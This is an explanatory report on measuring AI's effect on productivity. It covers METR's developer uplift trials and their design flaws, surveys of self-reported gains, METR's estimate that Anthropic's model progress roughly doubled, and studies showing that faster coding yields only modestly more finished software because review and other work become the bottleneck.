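It matters to forecasters whether AI judgement is only behind coding or is also improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal work. If that ratio stayed the same, performance on real work would trail the benchmark trend by about five doublings (2⁵ = 32), or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, which would mean that performance on real work is also improving more slowly.

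That argument rests on limited data. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general ability scores, and the internal trend covers only June to October 2026. Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Much of the work is research, so it is weak evidence about running a business.

The evidence that AI's judgement is behind its coding is much stronger than the evidence that its judgement is improving more slowly. The explanations are also compatible, because an ability that is hard to score is hard both to train and to measure. Using the doubling time for coding to forecast planning would be a guess, and so would assuming that planning will stay at its current level.

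AI reviewers could change this if they can reliably tell good research from bad. Developers could then train agents on the reviewers' verdicts, as they now do with automated tests for code. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' own reviewer correctly rejected the drafts, but all the drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### What a usable measure would need

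To measure planning in economic terms, researchers would have to follow real firms and count the money they make or lose. They would randomly assign firms to get a plan from an AI model, a plan from a human adviser with the same information, or neither. They would also record each plan before anyone knew the outcome. They would track whether the firm followed the plan, because otherwise a good plan that the owner ignored would look like a bad one.

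Such a trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for a reliable comparison between two groups is:

firms per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation of profit / effect on profit)²

If the standard deviation of profit across firms is as large as the average profit, detecting a 5 per cent gain would take 16 × (1 / 0.05)² = 6,400 firms in each group. Under the same assumption, a trial with two groups of 320 firms, about the size of those in Kenya, could reliably detect only an average effect of about 22 per cent or more. Accounting for each firm's earlier profits would reduce the number needed, but probably not to a few hundred.

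Measuring a trend is harder still, because a later model may already have read how the old decisions turned out, so each new model has to be tested on new ones. These may be easier or harder than the last set. The second Kickstarter sample was harder to rank than the first because 31 per cent of its projects raised less than $100, compared with 20 per cent in the first. Researchers could check for such changes by running one old model alongside the new ones every time. If the old model's score fell, they would know that the task had become harder.

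When a test rates plans by expert opinion instead of profit, one expert is not enough. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. A fairer test would have several experts judge each plan and would include plans written by people, without telling the experts which ones those were.

Forecasters would also need early signs that predict later profit. To look for one, researchers could return to the 30 projects in the Kickstarter contest after two years and check whether those that raised the most money also delivered their products and stayed in business. If so, short forecasting contests could give an early indication of how well models choose between ventures. Researchers would still need longer trials to test how well models carry out a plan and respond to rivals.

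## How much faster do people work with AI coding tools?

Coding tools are easier to test than business advice because a developer can finish many tasks in the time a firm takes to carry out one plan. In METR's best-known trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, and each task counted as an observation.

Such trials measure uplift on single tasks, either from having an AI tool or from having a newer one. Forecasters often want to know about larger effects, such as how much more a researcher gets done in a year or how quickly an AI company improves its models, and speed on a single task is a poor guide to either.

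### From a coin flip to an estimate

Developers who choose when to use AI will mostly use it where they expect it to help, so comparing those tasks with the rest would partly compare tasks that suit AI with tasks that don't. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning tasks at random to either allow or forbid AI. The two groups of tasks are then similar on average, so any difference in time beyond what chance would produce comes from the AI.

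Researchers usually report the change in completion time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

If tasks take 80 minutes on average with AI and 100 minutes without it, the change in time is −20 per cent, and developers work 100 / 80 = 1.25 times as fast. Percentages and multiples are easy to confuse, since 50 per cent less time means twice the speed.

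Some tasks take ten minutes and others a day, and by bad luck most of the long ones may end up in one group. To reduce this problem, researchers can ask developers beforehand how long each task should take and adjust for the answers. In simplified form, they fit this equation:

log(time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + c × log(expected time)

"AI allowed" is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The change in time is e^b − 1, so if b is 0.174, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

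Developers also need to define their tasks before the coin flip. Otherwise a developer with AI might split one job into three small ones and seem to finish three times as much.

Experimental results go out of date quickly, because better models may come out while researchers are still recruiting developers, waiting for them to do the work or analysing the times. Better tools also make it harder to find developers who will do half of their work without them, which eventually undermined METR's experiment.

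### The first trials

The early experiments tested code completion, in which a tool suggests the next lines as a programmer types. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Some had GitHub Copilot, which could suggest whole functions, and they finished in 56 per cent less time than the rest.

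*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes that task as unrepresentative of most software work. It was very basic, the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. In a second experiment, which used an artificial task, AI reduced the time taken by 21 per cent. In a third, people with AI met a task's requirements at a 65 per cent higher rate.

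Other researchers studied developers doing their normal jobs and found increases of 14 to 51 per cent in the amount of code or the number of saved changes or pull requests they produced. These counts can rise without a gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code that does the same thing. The early evidence came either from artificial tasks or from measures that AI could inflate. Early studies also tended to find the largest gains among less experienced workers, and few looked at highly skilled ones.

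### The slowdown of 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR designed their trial to fill these gaps. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new code.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR trained them to use Cursor and paid them $150 an hour. They worked from February to June 2025, on tasks that averaged two hours.

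Developers recorded their screens, which let METR check that they followed the rules. They reported their own working times, including time spent correcting the code after another developer had reviewed it. Without the correction time, a tool that quickly produced a poor first version would seem to save more time than it did.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Nobody had expected this.

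| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' estimate after the trial is the most troubling figure for forecasters. After months of doing the tasks, they still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down. A survey of the same developers would have shown a speedup, and many published figures on AI and productivity come from surveys.

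Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. Many of the apparent causes were specific to this setting, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. Familiarity with the code may explain part of the result. METR had found that maintainers fixed problems in their own software 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, so maintainers might save no time with a tool that would save a contractor hours.

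The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the trial only just rules out no effect. It also covers only one group of developers using one generation of tools. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what repeat trials might find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The likely range for the effect of AI is from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more, even with no further progress in AI. The chance that AI slows developers down on average falls to between 66 and 79 per cent. The trial is better evidence that developers misjudge their own speed than that AI slowed programmers in general.

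### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results but calls them an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

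The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have to do half of their tasks unaided. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

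The measured time saving will be too low if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to two hours each. The ten tasks take 100 hours without AI and 76 with it, a saving of 24 per cent. If the developer leaves out the two tasks with the largest savings, the other eight take 80 hours without AI and 72 with it, and the measured saving is only 10 per cent.

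METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. The refusals seem to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing people are the heaviest users of AI, who may matter most to a forecast. Developers also sometimes failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would also hide some of the benefit.

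Other errors could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Counting the waiting time for every task would make AI look slower than it was, while leaving out time spent checking on an agent would make it look faster. Some also said that the quality of their work, including how many tests they wrote, differed with and without AI.

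Based partly on what participants said, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much. Drawing a trend line through the two trials would be worse than drawing none, because as tools improve, more of the developers who gain most will refuse to take part. The measured speedup could then level off while the real one keeps growing.

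METR has considered several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. METR could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study. This would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the tool, but even more of them would refuse, and the results would be less precise because they would compare different people. METR also considered giving everyone the same task.

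### A newer model against an older one

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot METR ran in November 2026 in which all participants worked on a fixed task and could use AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on new data.

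People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The design avoids most of the follow-up's problems. Nobody had to work without AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part. There was only one task, so participants couldn't leave out the tasks that suited the newer model. A computer can time the finished script, so the comparison doesn't depend on opinions of the code. Counting only active human time reduces confusion about what to record while an agent runs on its own.

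The pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast at this task as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast (1.2 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast as unaided. A forecaster needs the comparison with no AI to estimate how productivity has changed since 2022.

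A result from one task is also weak evidence about others, and this task suits AI unusually well because the goal is clear and a short run is enough to check whether a change has worked. The speedup might be much smaller on tasks that depend on knowing what a customer wants or deciding which experiment is worth running.

The multiple also depends on where researchers compare the two groups. Suppose people with the older model take five hours to cut the script's runtime to 31 minutes and eight hours to cut it to 30, while people with the newer model take four hours and 4.4 hours. The group with the newer model is 1.25 times as fast to 31 minutes but 1.8 times as fast to 30, because the group with the older model needed three hours to cut the last minute. Publishing the whole curve for each group would show whether this had happened.

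Researchers could repeat this kind of comparison for each new model, which would give forecasters a series of results to extrapolate from. If the next model were 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5, the combined speedup over the two steps would be 2.7 times. But researchers would have to keep changing the task as models approached the best possible result, and multiplying gains from different tasks assumes that they represent the same kind of work.

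### From one task to a researcher's output

A researcher who codes faster still has to read, think, attend meetings and wait for experiments. If the mix of work stays the same, the overall gain is:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s / g)

If coding took a share s of a researcher's time before AI and is now g times as fast, the researcher works 1 / (1 - s + s / g) times as fast overall. For example, if coding took 40 per cent of the time and is now three times as fast, the researcher works 1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 3) = 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.67.

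However, researchers don't keep the same mix of work. One at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more experiments (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The formula can't include the value of ones that nobody would have run before.

Those extra experiments also make uplift harder to define. METR separates the gain on tasks people did before AI, the gain on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to make one interactive chart a month because each took a day, and now has an agent make 20. Making them by hand would take 20 days, but the researcher hasn't gained 20 days, because nobody would have spent that long on charts. Records of people's work with agents have the same problem. In a METR research note, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts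 of METR technical staff's sessions with the agent Claude Code to look for an upper bound on their productivity gains, rather than a direct estimate.

*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. They reported that AI had made them three times as fast, at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

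METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. A strong one comes from its own trial, where developers in the spring of 2025 believed they were saving a fifth of their time but were actually losing time. If people exaggerate by the same amount each time, their answers may still show a rise from year to year. But the workers estimated the 2025 figure from memory a year later, so they may have assumed that the gain had grown.

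Surveys at AI companies have similar weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that the results gave little evidence of how much risk automated research posed. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Kwa (2026) tried to infer researchers' overall speed from how much code they merge. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argues that if a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves. In one simple model, output grows by a factor of 8^s, where s is coding's share of research work, so output doubles if that share is one third. Others at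 METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The weakest assumption is probably that new and old lines are equally valuable, because agents can easily write long code.

Some of the disagreement is about what "more productive" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a strict test for a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be equally happy to give up AI completely in exchange for its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much. Someone could truthfully report coding four times as fast even if their overall gain fell far short of this test.

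### How fast a laboratory improves its models

Faster researchers don't speed up an AI company's progress by the same factor. Researchers who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. A company's progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as hiring.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a laboratory's progress. METR staff worked with Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models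 itself.

The assessment concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which include much of coding but little of strategic planning.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of new Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

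The interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choices METR made in the analysis. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are.

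The choice of starting period also matters. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration, though scores for unreleased models make this less likely to be the full explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one.

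### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused four-fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR's range for the total increase is 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the same share would put AI's effect alone at about 1.2 to 2.6 times. The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, so this range is too narrow.

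METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. It thinks that factors other than AI probably had a large influence in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest reason. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

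The same assessment cites informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company could be progressing only twice as fast, because much of the work of improving a model is not something any one person does at a desk.

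### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could say where redactions mattered, but it could not publish key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in training methods, or details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

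*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Forecasts of whether AI's contribution to its own development will keep growing depend heavily on that finding, but the material on bottlenecks is missing, so nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence for it.

METR disclosed some pressures on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the main conclusion.

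According to Brinsa, Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version of the same report and used one of its leading indicators to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times, which is indistinguishable from a doubling given the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

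If Anthropic releases the models whose scores METR saw, Epoch AI and other outsiders can test them to see whether the steeper trend holds. They can't check AI's share of the acceleration just by testing the models, because METR based that judgement on interviews and internal records as well as scores.

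## Why does much faster coding produce only somewhat more software?

As with researchers, faster coding speeds up a whole software job only somewhat, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour job and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole job goes 1.25 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

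Thirty per cent is a plausible figure for coding's share of software work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 per cent. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a review of earlier research in which developers spent anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent of their time coding. If coding were instant, a job that is 9 per cent coding would go 1.1 times as fast, and one that is 61 per cent coding would go 2.6 times as fast.

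The same arithmetic means that pass-through shrinks as coding speeds up. Tripling coding speed is a 200 per cent gain in coding and a 25 per cent gain on the whole job, so one-eighth of the coding gain passes through. At ten times the speed, the gains are 900 per cent and 37 per cent. A forecaster who assumed that one-eighth would still pass through would predict an overall gain of 113 per cent, about three times the correct figure.

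### Can more code make up for less review?

The calculation assumes that the rest of the job always takes the same number of hours. In practice, a team might need less review for each change, or more. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers have 10 hours a week for review, each change takes an hour to check, and AI doubles the number of changes from 10 to 20. If every change still needs an hour, the team finishes 10 a week, as before, and the elasticity is zero. If the agents test their own changes thoroughly enough to halve the review time, the team finishes all 20. The agents' work has then replaced some of the human review, and the elasticity is higher.

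When the elasticity is below one, even unlimited code can raise output only to a ceiling, which depends heavily on the exact elasticity. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) considers a case in which code and human effort start out equally important. Unlimited code would raise output by 26 per cent at an elasticity of 0.25, double it at 0.5, and multiply it by eight at 0.75.

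### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's confidential data on who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Autocomplete is the kind of tool that the first trials tested. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as the online version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task without supervision and then submit a pull request.

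The researchers used a matched event study, pairing each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who never did. They used the second developer's records from exactly a year earlier, because someone who seems to work without AI in 2025 may be using it privately. They then measured how each pair's output changed between the 11 weeks before adoption and weeks 21 to 30 after it, when the initial experimenting had died down.

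| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

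Demirer and colleagues report that commits rise by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when interactive agents are added, and 180 per cent with all three kinds of tool. With all three, projects rise by only 50 per cent and releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, by 30 per cent.

These totals add up effects on different developers, some from 2022 and some from 2025, so probably nobody's output rose by exactly these amounts. The 30 per cent for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release by themselves. It is fairer to compare the first two generations' effect on commits, 145 per cent, with their effect on releases, which is about a fifth as large.

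The figure for releases is the least certain in the table. Releases rose by 29 per cent among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex. The estimate also covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, about one in six of the Claude Code group. If AI helped other people publish their first piece of software, the estimate would not include those releases.

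The gains in commits probably overstate the growth in total code, because they are averages that count every developer equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 per cent. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active.

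Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits settled 23 per cent higher after developers adopted it. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the gain from interactive agents, but not most of it.

### Estimating the elasticity

Demirer and colleagues also modelled how much of a gain survives from one row of the table to the next:

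growth at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here A is the growth factor at the earlier stage, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that stage's output and the work people add to it. For small changes, θ is the percentage by which the next stage grows when the earlier one grows by 1 per cent. The values that best fit the autocomplete column are σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which give ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the number of commits multiplies the number of pull requests by [0.75 × 2^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.43.

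The gain shrinks in this way at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. With these values, even unlimited lines of code would increase releases by only about 9 per cent, so autocomplete had already achieved about as much as a tool that only writes code could.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, well above that ceiling, so they must also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. They also raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages as the tools improve, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow.

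The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate based on a handful of figures about a 2022 tool. The formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at every stage and that developers don't spend their saved time on review. The researchers call the model highly stylised and the estimate only suggestive.

A blog post about the study, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), applies Amdahl's law to the same results. It calculates that about 35 per cent of the work had sped up in each of the three generations, which would limit the increase in releases to just over 50 per cent however fast coding became. These figures use commits to measure coding speed. With lines of code instead, the share is about 24 per cent and the limit about 32 per cent. The calculation is therefore useful for showing that a limit exists, but not for estimating it precisely.

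### More apps, but no more use

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

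Total use of the new apps did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores with usage data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

App store usage may be flat because the extra apps are worse, or because people have no more time to find and try them. The data can't separate the two explanations, but the difference matters for a forecast because better AI could improve weak apps but wouldn't give people more time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while companies have many tasks that software could still take over. App stores contain little of the software that companies write for themselves, so flat usage there doesn't show that the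 extra code was useless to companies.

### Inside 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed about 300 million work events, including code changes, progress on tasks and calendar entries, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work.

Firms bought AI tools at different times, partly because legal and security checks took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton used this variation in a staggered difference-in-differences design, comparing changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes over the same months at firms that adopted them later or never. The comparison is fair if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the tools.

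AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects, and only one of these, a 9 per cent rise in commits, was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in finished work after firms adopted agents. The number of tasks that teams completed and put into use rose slightly, as did the number of larger projects they finished, but neither rise was distinguishable from zero, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Finished work therefore grew at most about 40 per cent as much as lines of code did, and possibly not at all. A shift to bigger tasks could have hidden a real gain, so the researchers also trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length didn't change.

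Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between the gains in coding speed and software output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision.

They found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff. The estimate for engineering staff alone is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a firm could have cut one engineering job in ten without the study detecting it.

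### Why the estimates differ

Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents increased commits by 109 per cent, while Chen and Stratton found that agents increased them by 20 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from who counts as an adopter. The first study followed individuals who had chosen to use a tool, while the second counted everyone at a firm that had bought one. If only a quarter of a firm's engineers used an agent and each produced 80 per cent more commits, the firm's total would rise by 20 per cent. A company forecasting its own output needs the average for the whole firm, but the effect on individual users is a better guide to what could happen once everyone uses the tools.

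Early adopters also differ from other developers. A developer who installs Claude Code soon after its launch may be unusually keen or about to start a new project, and matching on past activity removes only part of this difference. The date a firm buys a licence depends less on any one person's enthusiasm, but engineers at firms that haven't yet bought one may use AI through their own accounts, which would make the measured effect too small.

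The two studies also count different things as output. A release can contain one small repair or a year's work, and many online services change continuously without publishing releases. A completed task at a company is closer to something a customer or manager asked for, but each firm decides what counts as a task. Neither measure reflects how much the result was worth. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from whether people used the apps. Chen and Stratton saw the problems that reviewers raised, which may not include faults that appeared only after release.

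Both studies are already old for a technology that changes this quickly. Developers in the first study took up agents during 2025, and both studies' records of engineers' work end in March 2026. METR estimated that time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, they would have doubled about twice between March and December.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

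*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer ordered the company to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are close to a best case.

By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. He et al. compare each developer with colleagues in the same month and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at once, so they can't tell how much of it also came from AI.

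Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

Quality did not obviously suffer. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and repairs soon after a merge were no more common than new features. But these checks miss security holes, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The study also measures output only up to merged code, so it doesn't show whether customers got twice as many useful features.

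### Will human work remain the bottleneck?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect much faster coding to produce only somewhat more software. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering a product that a team can be accountable for. They argue that AI has shortened the building stage, but that better models alone will not shorten the other two. When AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so firms compete on harder decisions that still need people. Someone also has to be accountable when software fails, which requires understanding it.

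Parts of this argument are hard to test. There might always be harder decisions to make, but making them might take far fewer people. Accountability depends on law and custom as well as on what AI can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that society can choose to keep people responsible even if the technical obstacles disappear. A forecaster who accepts their conclusion is therefore also predicting what lawmakers and managers will choose.

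In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) expects agents to take over most review. He argues that when agents write code faster than people can read it, reviewers start approving changes that merely look right, so human review adds delay but little safety. He proposes that independent agents check routine changes and people review only risky changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

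The growth in approvals without comments at the company in He and colleagues' study fits Monperrus's account of human review. His evidence that agents would review code better is weaker. Part of it is scores on SWE-bench, but maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed that benchmark's tests. An agent may also miss mistakes that a similar model made when writing the code. Monperrus suggests using several different models as reviewers, which would help only if they miss different mistakes.

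Automating review would also speed up the whole job less than one might expect from the queues. Monperrus cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their hours reviewing code. If review took 12 hours of the 100-hour job and AI did all the coding and review, 58 hours would remain. The job would be 1.72 times as fast, compared with 1.43 times if AI did only the coding. To make it three times as fast, AI would have to remove two-thirds of all the hours, including many now spent on requirements, debugging and meetings.

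Removing a queue can still shorten the wait for finished software. In *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), Assembled co-founder Wang reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after the company's engineers adopted coding agents. The company then built an AI reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and Wang calls the early results very promising. The wider evidence is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) links AI involvement in reviews to shorter delays in some groups of projects and longer delays in others.

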